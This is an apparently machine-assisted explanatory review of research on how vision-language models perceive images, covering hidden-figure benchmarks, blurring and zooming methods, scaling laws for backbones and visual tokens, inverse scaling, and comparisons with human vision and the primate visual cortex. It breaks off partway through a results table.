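Some pictures hide a large figure in fine texture, like the castle in the Turing Eye Test whose details form letters. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested eleven models on 112 generated scenes with hidden words or objects. The models recognised at most about 5% of them, and naming the hidden content in the question helped little. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the same models scored between 91% and 100%.

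*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without being given the size of the hidden figure in advance. Suppose a picture of a snowy valley, 1,000 pixels on each side, hides a digit 5 that is 700 pixels tall, with strokes about 100 pixels wide. Branches and rocks form a texture that repeats every 20 pixels or so, about 50 times across the picture. The digit consists mainly of changes in brightness over much longer distances.

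The software first separates the picture into waves of different frequencies. It keeps only those that repeat at most 500λ times across the picture, where λ sets the strength of the blur. It then shrinks the result by a factor s and places it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size. It does this three times:

| Version | λ | Repetitions kept | s | Size of the shrunken picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
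| Strong | 0.012 | up to 6 | 0.1 | 100 × 100 pixels |
| Medium | 0.024 | up to 12 | 0.2 | 200 × 200 pixels |
| Weak | 0.050 | up to 25 | 0.4 | 400 × 400 pixels |

All three versions remove the branches. The strong one leaves a blurred 5 about 70 pixels tall on a white background, which a model can read much as it would a printed digit. A string of small characters would be illegible at that strength, so the weaker versions are meant to keep it readable. The model receives the original, all three versions and a note that they show the same hidden content.

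On the researchers' own test images, this raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 13.0% to 84.0%. Other models also improved, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 41.9% on realistic scenes, up from 3.5%. Telling models to imagine squinting made almost no difference. The next table gives Qwen3-VL's accuracy in per cent with parts of the method removed.

| What the model received with the original | Large characters | Medium | Small |
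|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Strong version only | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Medium version only | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Weak version only | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Three versions, shrunk but not blurred | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Three versions, blurred but not shrunk | 42.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

No single version works well at every size, which is the best argument for using several scales. The three extra images increase the response time from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

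Some evidence supports the comparison with human squinting. Given unlimited time, ten people identified about 99% of the hidden characters, and all of them squinted or moved back from the screen without being told to. When each picture appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%. So people also benefit from looking again, but even with one second they did far better than the unaided models.

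### What the blur reveals about the model

Blurring gives the vision encoder an easier input without changing Qwen3-VL's weights, so the model must already have had the ability to read the characters but couldn't use it on the original picture. Gao and colleagues instead got a related model to read hidden text by retraining its vision encoder.

But separating a coarse shape from fine texture is part of seeing, and people can do it without a program to choose three strengths of blur. Here the filter does it for the model, so the result shows that Qwen3-VL can recognise a figure once something else has isolated it.

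The method also helps with some other pictures. With settings chosen on hidden characters, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 97.5% on hidden animals and from 8.5% to 51.5% on hidden clothes. Training a smaller model on 2,500 of the character images left its accuracy on other hidden patterns about as low as before. Tu and colleagues found that scores on ordinary questions stayed within three points of their usual level, but only because the model could still see the original image. Without it, accuracy on SimpleVQA, a test of facts about images, fell from 47.5% to 5.0%.

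Other hidden figures need different treatment. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,813 images in which the viewer must assemble a whole from incomplete or disguised parts. Blurring should help with the words hidden in scenes, but it can't restore strokes cut out of a word or reverse mirrored text. The set also includes abstract portraits and phrases completed by a shadow. Eleven models averaged 18.68% across the 12 types of image, compared with 66.43% for seven people on a sample. The same models averaged 78.39% on ordinary animal photographs.

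### Enlarging a detail without losing the whole

Blurring would be the wrong treatment for a narrow gap or a thin stripe. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, December 2026) describes a photograph in which four white stripes on a shoe fit into about two visual tokens. A Qwen3.8 model counted three stripes. When software enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes covered about eight tokens and the model counted four. The enlargement gave the model more tokens for the same information.

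To find out how much detail a token can carry, the researchers trained simple decoders to reconstruct small image regions from the encoder's output. Reconstruction became poor once a pattern repeated more than 0.77 times per token. The shoe's stripes repeated about 2.03 times per token at the original size and 0.51 times after enlargement.

ResVision uses this limit to choose a size for each image. It looks at the most detailed parts of the picture and finds the frequency f, in repetitions per pixel, below which 90% of their variation lies. Each token covers 32 pixels in each direction, so the enlargement is

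s = 32f / 0.77.

If f is 0.06, each side becomes about 2.5 times longer. An image 800 pixels square would then use about 3,900 tokens instead of 625, just under the method's limit of 4,096. A smooth photograph gets fewer tokens. Across 29 benchmarks, this rule was slightly more accurate than enlarging every image to the limit, and it used 40% fewer input tokens.

The model can then ask for a closer view of one region. ResVision returns the enlarged crop along with the whole picture, where a box marks the cropped area. Similarly, a person looking closely at one shoe still sees the rest of the scene, less sharply, around it. In one test question, the model had to count the vertical lines in cell D6 of a table. A crop made the lines clear but cut off the row and column labels, and with only the crop, the model answered 2, 4 and 3 in three attempts. It gave the correct answer, 3, every time when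 it also received the whole table.

The comparison method in that example was *VISTA* (2026), which stores images at full detail and lets a model return to them. An agent using it completed all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The table shows the methods' percentage scores on BabyVision, the test of early visual skills, averaged over four models, including Kimi K3 and a Qwen3.8 model.

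| Type of task | Single look | VISTA | ResVision | Gain over VISTA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 42.33 | 53.37 | 78.12 | 24.74 |
| Visual pattern recognition | 64.05 | 72.06 | 90.36 | 18.30 |
| Spatial perception | 39.65 | 49.91 | 68.13 | 18.22 |
| Visual tracking | 39.96 | 41.87 | 50.70 | 8.84 |

Visual tracking improved least, and 50.7% is far below the 94.6% that adults scored in BabyVision's study. Zooming in helps when the answer depends on a detail in one place. Following a line through a tangle also requires keeping track of the same line from one crossing to the next, and separate close-ups may not help much with that.

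Some of the large gains elsewhere come from avoiding a weakness in how the language backbone counts, rather than from repairing the encoder. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier could read the number of shapes from the encoder's output every time. The full model counted almost perfectly when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but it was always wrong when there were more. Enlarging the image avoids this problem by giving each shape its own token.

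Gains on other tasks were smaller and less consistent. ResVision's average over all 29 benchmarks was 1.5 to 4.8 points higher than VISTA's, depending on the model, but some scores fell. On five benchmarks of fine detail, ResVision corrected 2,518 of VISTA's wrong answers but got 936 wrong that VISTA had got right. ResVision took 1.07 to 1.36 times as long as a single look. The researchers measured the 0.77 limit on Qwen3.8's encoder and applied it to all four models, so a limit measured separately for each might work better.

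### Cropping where the model already attends

A model's internal attention can also indicate where to crop. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that four models attended strongly to the right part of an image whether or not they answered correctly. HiPerson, a method that Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond the Panorama*, uses this signal. It measures how much attention each patch p receives from the user's question, and divides it by the attention the patch receives from a neutral request to describe the image:

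r_p = A_p(question) / A_p(neutral request).

Suppose the question is about a shop sign. A patch of the sign might receive 0.02 of the attention for the question and 0.005 for the neutral request, a ratio of 4. A person in the foreground might receive 0.03 both times, a ratio of 1. The sign has the higher ratio, although the person attracts more attention. HiPerson combines this map of ratios with a second map from a separate model that matches images to text. It then tries windows of several sizes and enlarges the region that stands out most from its surroundings. The model receives both the crop and the whole image, with instructions to describe the detail, locate it in the scene and then answer.

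Yi and colleagues compare this to a person who finds a likely region, looks closely and checks it against the context. On V\*, a test of small objects in large photographs, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 54.5% for an old LLaVA model and from 51.8% to 74.9% for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. On a test of reading text in photographs, the LLaVA model took 1.12 seconds per question instead of 0.47.

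Much of the gain may come from the step-by-step instructions rather than from looking more closely. For LLaVA, cropping alone added 2.6 points on V\*, and adding the instructions brought the total gain to 14.1 points. The starting scores also look low. Qwen3-VL began at 60.2% on document questions, while Kan and colleagues reported 95.3% for a smaller Qwen3-VL on the same benchmark. Differences in scoring may explain part of this gap, but HiPerson might add less to a model with normal starting scores.

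*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested models trained to use a cropping tool, both with and without the tool. Most of the improvement came from the models getting better at answering without it. Training also improved their use of the tool, but mainly by reducing the errors that cropping caused. It did little to help them use crops to answer questions they couldn't already answer unaided. So part of the improvement that Yao and colleagues found after training on screens may have had little to do with the crops.

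### Running some layers twice

A model can also look back at an image without receiving a new one. In *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) rerun some of the language backbone's layers before the model produces each word. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which has 36 layers, their method runs the first 35 and finds the nine consecutive layers that attended most to the visual tokens. It then passes the 35th layer's output through those nine again before sending it to the last layer.

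The gains were small, and responses took 1.7 times as long. Qwen3-VL answered 82.3% of MMVP's 300 individual questions correctly, up from 79.0%, a gain of ten questions. Its score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 69.0% to 69.9%. A 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model didn't improve its MMVP score.

Choosing the layers by their attention to the image also made little difference for Qwen3-VL. The model scored 69.93% on RealWorldQA with the chosen layers and 69.89% when Yang and colleagues picked nine suitable layers at random. Extra computation may explain most of the benefit for this model, although random layers slightly lowered a smaller model's scores on two benchmarks. The second pass uses the same visual tokens as the first, so it can't recover details that the encoder left out.

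### More reasoning and specialist tools

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested how extra reasoning and tools affected the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and compared it with other leading systems, specialist programs and people. With more reasoning, Astra reached the reference scores for spatial questions about flat images, for locating objects in three dimensions, and for generating and editing images. In the three-dimensional task, a model may recognise a chair immediately but still need to work out its position, size and orientation.

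Tools made Astra better at reading charts, counting and locating findings in medical images. To count, it first pointed to each object and then counted the points. In the main results, though, Astra was still 11.3 points below people at counting and 20.3 points below a specialist program on the medical task. Segmentation improved with more reasoning and then levelled off. The researchers write that this wasn't enough to match specialists. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, where Astra is 4.3 points ahead of the specialist on still images.

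High reasoning effort cost up to 13.22 times as much as low effort, sometimes for a small gain. Answers with tools cost only 1.04 to 1.20 times as much as answers without them, but both already used very high reasoning effort, so the total cost of a tool-assisted answer can be much greater than those figures suggest.

Rasheed and colleagues also describe giving the general model the output of specialist programs, such as a depth map for comparing distances or object outlines for counting. A model that reads distances from a depth map may be no better at judging them from the photograph alone. A request to describe a kitchen, for example, is unlikely to prompt the model to call a depth program, so it may not mention that a cup is about to fall off the table.

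## Whether larger models see better, 2025 and 2026

Longer reasoning and extra views add computation to every answer. Developers can also build a larger model, which has usually worked for text: bigger language models trained on more data make fewer errors. Whether it works for vision depends partly on what grows, because researchers use "scale" for four different things:

- the size of the language backbone, measured in parameters (the numbers a network learns during training)
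- the size of the vision encoder
- the number of visual tokens, which often rises with the size of the image
- the amount of training data and computation

A model's vision encoder and language model don't always grow together. Qwen3-VL grows from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, while its vision encoder grows only from about 0.3 billion to 0.4 billion, according to the list of encoders that Saxena and colleagues compiled. The largest version therefore has a much larger language model to process visual tokens, but the encoder that produces those tokens is almost the same size.

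### Growing one part at a time

Some of the clearest evidence that backbone size matters for vision comes from *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025). Endo and Yeung-Levy trained four models on the same data with the same type of encoder, and varied only the backbone, from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion. As the backbone shrank, scores on school science questions fell only modestly, while scores for locating described objects fell by 48% and scores on a test of which images look alike fell by 38%.

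Researchers separated seeing from reasoning by dividing the work between two models. One looked at the picture and wrote notes on what was relevant to the question, and a text-only model answered from the notes. Shrinking only the note-writing model's backbone from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on the kinds of task it had trained on, and by 7 points on a separate benchmark. On many tasks, this lowered accuracy as much as shrinking the reasoning model did. The notes are an imperfect measure of perception, since a small model may detect a detail but leave it out.

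Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that a small backbone can hold fewer skills, while ordinary training demands many different visual skills. They therefore trained a small note-writing model to do one consistent job, extracting the details each question needs. After they added step-by-step reasoning, their system beat an earlier one on a wide range of tasks, even though its note-writer was about 12 times smaller and its reasoning model 41 times smaller.

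*NaViL* (2025) measured the effects of enlarging a model's encoder and backbone separately. Each time the backbone grew by the same factor, loss on held-out data fell by about the same amount. Enlarging the encoder helped up to a point and then made little difference, apparently because the backbone was then limiting performance. But a model with lower loss may not judge depth or length any better.

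*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) scales the vision encoder and the backbone together, with backbones from 0.6 billion to 6.4 billion parameters. At every size, models with no parameters reserved for vision needed about three times as much training computation to match the average question-answering score of models with an encoder. Vision-only layers at the start of the backbone worked about as well as a separate encoder trained from scratch. Reserving some capacity for vision is therefore useful, even if adding more eventually stops helping.

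### A formula for backbone size and visual tokens

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, released in October, proposed a formula for how error depends on the backbone and the number of visual tokens. They call it the Separable Law:

L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β.

L is the share of questions a model gets wrong, N is the size of its backbone in billions of parameters, and R is the number of visual tokens it receives. The term A/N^α is the error that a larger backbone can remove. A sets how big this term is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. B/R^β is the error that more visual tokens can remove, with B and β acting as A and α do. e∞ is the error floor, which the formula predicts will remain however large N and R become.

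Suppose e∞ = 0.10, A = 0.3, B = 4, and α and β are both 0.5. These constants are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows the resulting errors in per cent.

| Backbone (billions of parameters) | Visual tokens | Floor | Backbone term | Token term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| 16 | 400 | 10 | 7.5 | 20 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
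| 16 | 1,600 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 10 | 3.75 | 5 | 18.75 |

Quadrupling the backbone from 4 billion to 16 billion parameters cuts error by 7.5 points whether the model has 400 tokens or 1,600. The law is called separable because this reduction doesn't depend on the number of tokens. An alternative formula that multiplies the two terms fitted the researchers' data with 53% more squared error.

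For small errors, adding the terms gives nearly the same result as the earlier calculation, in which accuracy was the product of what the encoder supplies and what the backbone uses. If each stage fails on 10% of questions, multiplying the success rates gives an error of 19%, and adding the failure rates gives 20%.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the law to 26 released models from the InternVL and Qwen families, with backbones from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on four benchmarks of large, detailed images, resized to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer side. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, and almost 537,000 answers. The fitted formulas accounted for about 90% of the variation in error.

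The evidence about visual tokens comes mainly from the Qwen models, whose token counts rose 34-fold to 88-fold when the longer side of an image grew from 224 to 2,048 pixels. InternVL's token counts typically rose only 1.2-fold, because it cuts most images into the same number of tiles whatever their size. For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17, so doubling the number of tokens would shrink the token term by about 11%.

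The relative sizes of the terms varied with the task. For a Qwen3-VL model with 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens, the fit predicts an error of about 29% on V\*, which tests perception of small objects in large photographs. About 23 points come from the token term, 6 from the backbone term, and almost none from the floor. On TreeBench, which asks about small targets in cluttered scenes, the fit predicts an error of about 55% for the same model, 40 points of it from the floor. More tokens should therefore help a good deal on V\* and much less on TreeBench.

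### Questions that stay wrong

Zhao and colleagues then fitted perception and reasoning questions separately. Five of the 25 perception fits and five of the 15 reasoning fits had an error floor of at least 20%. Most of the others had a floor close to zero. When the researchers regrouped the questions by skill and type of scene, floors were mostly negligible for reading text and identifying objects. The highest floor, 78%, was for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images.

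A floor is an extrapolation to models and images larger than anyone tested, and some of the estimates are very uncertain. When the researchers refitted the law to resampled sets of images, the floor for Qwen3-VL on TreeBench ranged from 0.1% to 52%, while the floor for InternVL3.5 on another benchmark, MME-RealWorld, ranged only from 44% to 48%. Even a precisely estimated floor applies only to models built and trained like the ones in the sample, and a different encoder or different training data could lower it.

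Results on individual questions give more direct evidence because they require no extrapolation. The researchers tracked accuracy on each question across the backbone and image sizes of one model series, which produced 19,890 trajectories. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy was below 20%. An average could hide higher accuracy at the settings that used the most computation, so the researchers also checked those settings separately for 5,392 of the low-scoring trajectories. Accuracy was still below 20% in 85.3% of them.

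A score below 20% is worse than guessing on a four-option question, so it often means models keep choosing a wrong answer. The picture may mislead them all in the same way, but a mistake in the answer key would also produce low scores. About 18% of the questions that all five series answered were in the low-scoring group for every series.

Scale did affect some of these questions. Between the lowest and highest amounts of computation, the probability that models gave to the correct option rose by more than 5 points in 32.1% of the low-scoring trajectories and fell by more than 5 points in 27.8%. Only 8% to 10% of all the trajectories checked met a stricter definition, which required both a low score and almost no response to scale. It is therefore safer to say that models got most of these questions wrong at every size tested than to say that scale can't help with them.

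### When the smaller model does better

A larger model can also incorrectly answer questions that a smaller one gets right. Saxena and colleagues looked for this inverse scaling in 19 open models with about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, drawn from four families. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks without reasoning first.

Overall scores mostly rose with model size, but scores on BLINK's perception questions rose less consistently than those on MMMU's college-level problems. The table compares the scores, in per cent, of each family's 4-billion-parameter model and its largest model.

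| Family | Largest model (billions of parameters) | BLINK, 4B to largest | MMMU, 4B to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 235 | 66.4 → 68.8 | 48.7 → 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 241 | 46.7 → 57.9 | 50.3 → 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 43.6 → 57.4 | 39.3 → 50.6 |
| Molmo 2 | 8 | 63.5 → 59.3 | 46.3 → 48.0 |

Making Qwen3-VL 59 times as large barely improved its BLINK score. Gemma 3's score rose nearly 14 points with size, even though all its versions share one frozen encoder. This suggests that a larger or better-trained backbone can extract more from the same visual features. Li and colleagues found a contrast like Qwen3-VL's in *Visual Room 2.0*, where perception scores rose from 0.80 to 0.84 between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, while cognition scores rose from 0.65 to 0.75.

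To find reversals hidden by these averages, Saxena and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family on each benchmark's subtasks. For every subtask, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They recorded a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model was at least five questions ahead on a subtask with at least 20 questions.

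In BLINK's jigsaw task, the model chooses which of two pieces fills a gap in a picture. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly answered 44 of the 150 questions that the 32-billion version got wrong, and the larger model correctly answered 11 that the smaller one got wrong. The smaller model therefore led by 33 questions, or 22 percentage points. Its lead fell to 9 questions when the researchers swapped the two answer options, so the larger model's difficulty was partly with the order of the answers. The result for Molmo 2 is harder to dismiss, because its two models have encoders of the same design. The smaller one led by 31 questions at first and by 40 with the options swapped.

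In all, they found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). BLINK had the highest rate, with 95 cases in 658 comparisons (14.4%). Rates for different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, because a lead of five questions is 25 percentage points on a 20-question subtask but only about 3 on the jigsaw task. Many comparisons also involved models of similar size. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, they found 9 cases in 666 comparisons.

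### What the reversals mean

A search through more than 10,000 comparisons will turn up some reversals by luck. Saxena and colleagues also used the same answers to choose their cases and to test them for significance, which makes the effects look stronger than they are. Of the 375 cases, 133 were significant before correction for the number of tests, and 16 were significant after correction for all the comparisons. After the same correction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. It was ahead by some margin in 74.8% of all comparisons.

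The models also differed in more than size. Some of the larger ones were mixtures of experts, and excluding these left 193 of the 375 cases. In 104 of the 375, the two models had encoders of different sizes, and training data may have differed too. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 127 questions and judged about 16% to be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key.

The researchers next tested whether step-by-step reasoning would remove the reversals by rerunning both models with it in every case. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model led by at least five in 101. Some of this change was to be expected, because cases picked for a large lead tend to show a smaller one when retested. The smaller models also often did worse when they reasoned.

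On BLINK, 42.1% of the reversals remained after step-by-step reasoning, compared with 7.6% on MMMU's main test set. Reasoning therefore corrected more of the larger models' errors on college subjects than of their errors on visual tasks.

But a lower score on a visual task doesn't always mean that the model sees less. The most widespread reversal, found in all four families, was in the BLINK task of judging from two pictures whether the camera moved left or right. In a repeat test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 51.9%, about chance. The 32-billion version scored 24.1%, and 28.6% with the options swapped. Unless the answer key is very lopsided, a model can be wrong that often only if its answers depend on the movement. The 32-billion version may have noticed which way the objects shifted and drawn the opposite conclusion about the camera. In one example, the 2-billion and 32-billion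 models both described where a blue thermos stood in the pictures, but only the smaller one inferred the right direction.

### A peak at 8 billion parameters

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tests basic vision with 500 questions in ten tasks, such as reading clocks, tracing paths and finding hidden figures. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.32%, and GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.33%. The paper describes a "Scaling Law Paradox": Qwen3-VL scored 34.31% with 4 billion parameters, 38.58% with 8 billion and 36.27% with 30 billion.

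Wang and colleagues suggest that a more powerful language backbone overthinks simple visual tasks, but they didn't test this. The 2.3-point drop from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 30-billion one may not need that explanation. It could be chance, since a score near 37% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Also, the only 30-billion Qwen3-VL in Saxena and colleagues' list of the family is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so by that measure it is smaller than the 8-billion model.

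The other families don't show a clear peak. InternVL3.5 scored between 30% and 34% at all four sizes tested. LLaVA-NeXT rose from 23.78% with 8 billion parameters to 30.09% with 72 billion, then scored 29.78% with 110 billion. KidVis provides stronger evidence that all these open models were poor at such tasks than that larger ones were worse. Some visual tracking scores were no better than guessing, which would make any effect of size hard to detect.

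### A constant gap in chemistry

Kukreja and colleagues also found an aspect of vision that did not seem to improve with model size. In DISSECT, their test of school science diagrams, InternVL3's chemistry score rose from 33.6% with 1 billion parameters to 62.4% with 78 billion. The difference between the model's score with human-labelled diagrams and its lower score when it worked from its own descriptions indicates what those descriptions left out.

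| InternVL3 size (billions of parameters) | With human labels | From its own description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 58.7 | 5.8 |
| 78 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 5.7 |

The researchers think the encoder limits how much the model sees, so a larger backbone helps little. In biology, the difference narrowed from 5.5 to 4.3 points, perhaps because ordinary words on a diagram are easier to read than chemical notation.

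The larger model's descriptions may still have been somewhat more complete, even though the difference in points stayed the same. Using its own description, the 1-billion-parameter model reached 89% of the score it got with labels (43.5 ÷ 49.1), and the 78-billion-parameter model reached 92%. A weak reasoner can't make full use of good labels, so the difference stays small even if its own descriptions are poor. As the backbone gets better at chemistry, the model loses more marks for each missing detail.

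### More parameters and more visual training

The studies that compare released models show which one does better on a task, but they can't isolate the cause. The table shows what each of the seven studies varied.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Endo and Yeung-Levy | Backbone size | Little, by design |
| *NaViL* | Backbone size, encoder size and amount of data | Little, by design |
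| *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* | Total size, training computation and placement of the vision layers | Backbone and vision capacity grew together |
| Zhao and colleagues | Released model and number of visual tokens | Encoder and training |
| Saxena and colleagues | Released model | Encoder, training and parameters used per token |
| Wang and colleagues | Released model | Encoder, training and parameters used per token |
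| Kukreja and colleagues | Released model | Encoder and training |

The controlled experiments show that a larger backbone can improve perception, at least up to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons of released models extend to about 241 billion parameters and show uneven gains, with a few well-supported cases where a larger model did worse than a smaller one. They provide little evidence about the newest commercial models, whose scores have continued to rise but whose sizes are undisclosed.

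These results don't show whether more visual training would close the gap with people. The open model families often kept similar encoders as they grew, and their developers didn't hold the backbone constant while adding images, videos or tasks that require depth and position. *NaViL* and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* varied the amount of training, but they measured loss and general question-answering, and a model can improve on both without learning to follow a tangled line.

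Kan and colleagues came closer to the right test by adding visual codes as training targets for a 4-billion-parameter model. The model gained 5 to 6 points on counting, position and depth. That is more than Qwen3-VL gained on BLINK between its 4-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions, although the benchmarks differ. A fuller test would repeat the comparison at several model sizes, vary the amount of visual training at each size, and give people the same questions.

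## Whether more accurate models see more as people do

A model can answer more visual questions correctly without seeing the way people do. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in tails that open outwards. Most people see the line with the tails as longer. A model that measures the lines and calls them equal is therefore more accurate, but less human-like, than a model that picks the line with the tails.

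A test can therefore separate accuracy from human-likeness only where people make mistakes, or where there is no correct answer beyond what people judge. Some researchers still expect the two to rise together. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 hypothesis that networks trained on large, varied datasets tend to learn the same representations, because only one arrangement fits a dense enough sample of reality. The paper that proposed it speculated that the brain learns these representations too, though later work disputes that the principle always holds.

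### A cat with an elephant's skin

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In the best-known picture, a cat has an elephant's skin. People usually say "cat". The networks classified the pictures largely by texture, according to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025).

The usual measure is shape bias. If a network names the shape in S trials and the texture in T trials, its shape bias is

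S / (S + T).

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* gives results for five leading networks on pictures of this kind. The networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a shape bias of about 56% (35 ÷ 62). People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials when asked for it, and the texture in 56% when asked for that. The tests differed because only the people knew which cue to report, but people still named the shape more often than the networks named either cue.

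Shape bias alone can mislead. A network that names the shape in 9% of trials and the texture in 1% has a shape bias of 90%, even though it names neither in the other 90% of trials. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues against treating shape and texture as competing cues and proposes that models should combine them.

Geirhos and colleagues returned to the comparison in 2021, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, and found that larger training sets had narrowed part of the gap.

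### Agreement with behaviour and with the brain

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested the effect of scale more systematically. They trained more than 600 networks, varying network size and the number of training images. Most were image classifiers, and none were vision-language models.

They then compared each network with primates in two ways. For behaviour, they checked whether the network confused the same objects with one another as primates did, using 240 images. For the brain, they used recordings from four visual areas in monkeys. A simple regression learned to predict the recordings from the network's internal activity on 90% of the images, and the researchers scored its predictions on the rest. The fitted curves were

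behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)
brain: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16),

where S is agreement, with 1 as the maximum, and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, the first curve rises from about 0.19 to 0.54. The second rises only from 0.35 to 0.45, and it can never pass 0.48.

Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up current designs might be enough to match human behaviour at recognising objects, but won't produce better models of the brain. The match in behaviour improves very slowly with scale, since halving the remaining disagreement takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. They warn that these scaling curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Extra training images helped more than extra parameters, and they estimate that about 70% of any increase in scale should go to data.

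In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared released networks' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, with how well they predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps monkeys recognise objects. Predictions improved as accuracy rose to about 70%, then worsened as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on one version of ImageNet, predicted the brain activity no better than a small network from 2019.

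Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network. A network trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its images matched people best. More accurate networks matched people less, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. This is compatible with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding about behaviour, because two observers can confuse the same objects while relying on different parts of them.

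The disagreement about the brain is harder to resolve. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can only rise towards a limit, so it couldn't have shown a decline. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and those networks differed in design and training as well as accuracy. A later study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), favours a plateau. It used eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and agreement levelled off in all of them. It also checked some networks from the public library that Linsley and colleagues had used, and these followed the levelling curves.

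The height of the plateau depends partly on how researchers measure it. In the 2026 study, agreement improved most when the researchers used more brain recordings to fit the regression, which doesn't change the network. The measure can also hide differences between networks. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to design images that would make neurons fire at chosen levels.

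Neither team thinks the plateau is permanent. Gokce and colleagues trained networks on brain recordings alongside ordinary images, and for most datasets agreement kept rising as they added recordings. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had highlighted, which made the networks decide more like people and match the brain better. Muttenthaler and colleagues had similar success using human similarity judgements. A network's training data thus seems to matter more than its size. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, also found that size and performance didn't explain which features 162 vision models shared, although models with more of the shared features agreed better with human similarity judgements.

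### Gestalt tests from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8

Vision-language models are the main subject of a study by Athreya and Malladi (2026), *More Accurate, Less Human*. It covers 30 of them, 23 commercial and seven open, along with 15 vision encoders. The tests draw on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes, and reuse images or data from earlier experiments on people:

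- naming the object in a black silhouette, from 16 options
- choosing the odd one out among three colours
- choosing the odd one out among three photographed objects
- counting the colours of dots in a scatterplot

Only the silhouettes allow a direct comparison of accuracy with human-likeness, because each has a correct answer and a record of which people got it wrong. Athreya and Malladi measured human-likeness here by error consistency,

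κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

c_obs is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen if their errors fell on unrelated images. Suppose a model and a person each get 20 of 100 images wrong. Unrelated errors would coincide on about four images, so c_exp is 0.68. If they coincide on 12, the two agree on 84 images, and κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. If they coincide on only four, κ is zero, although the model is exactly as accurate as before.

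The table shows silhouette accuracy in per cent and error consistency. The human κ is the average for pairs of people.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
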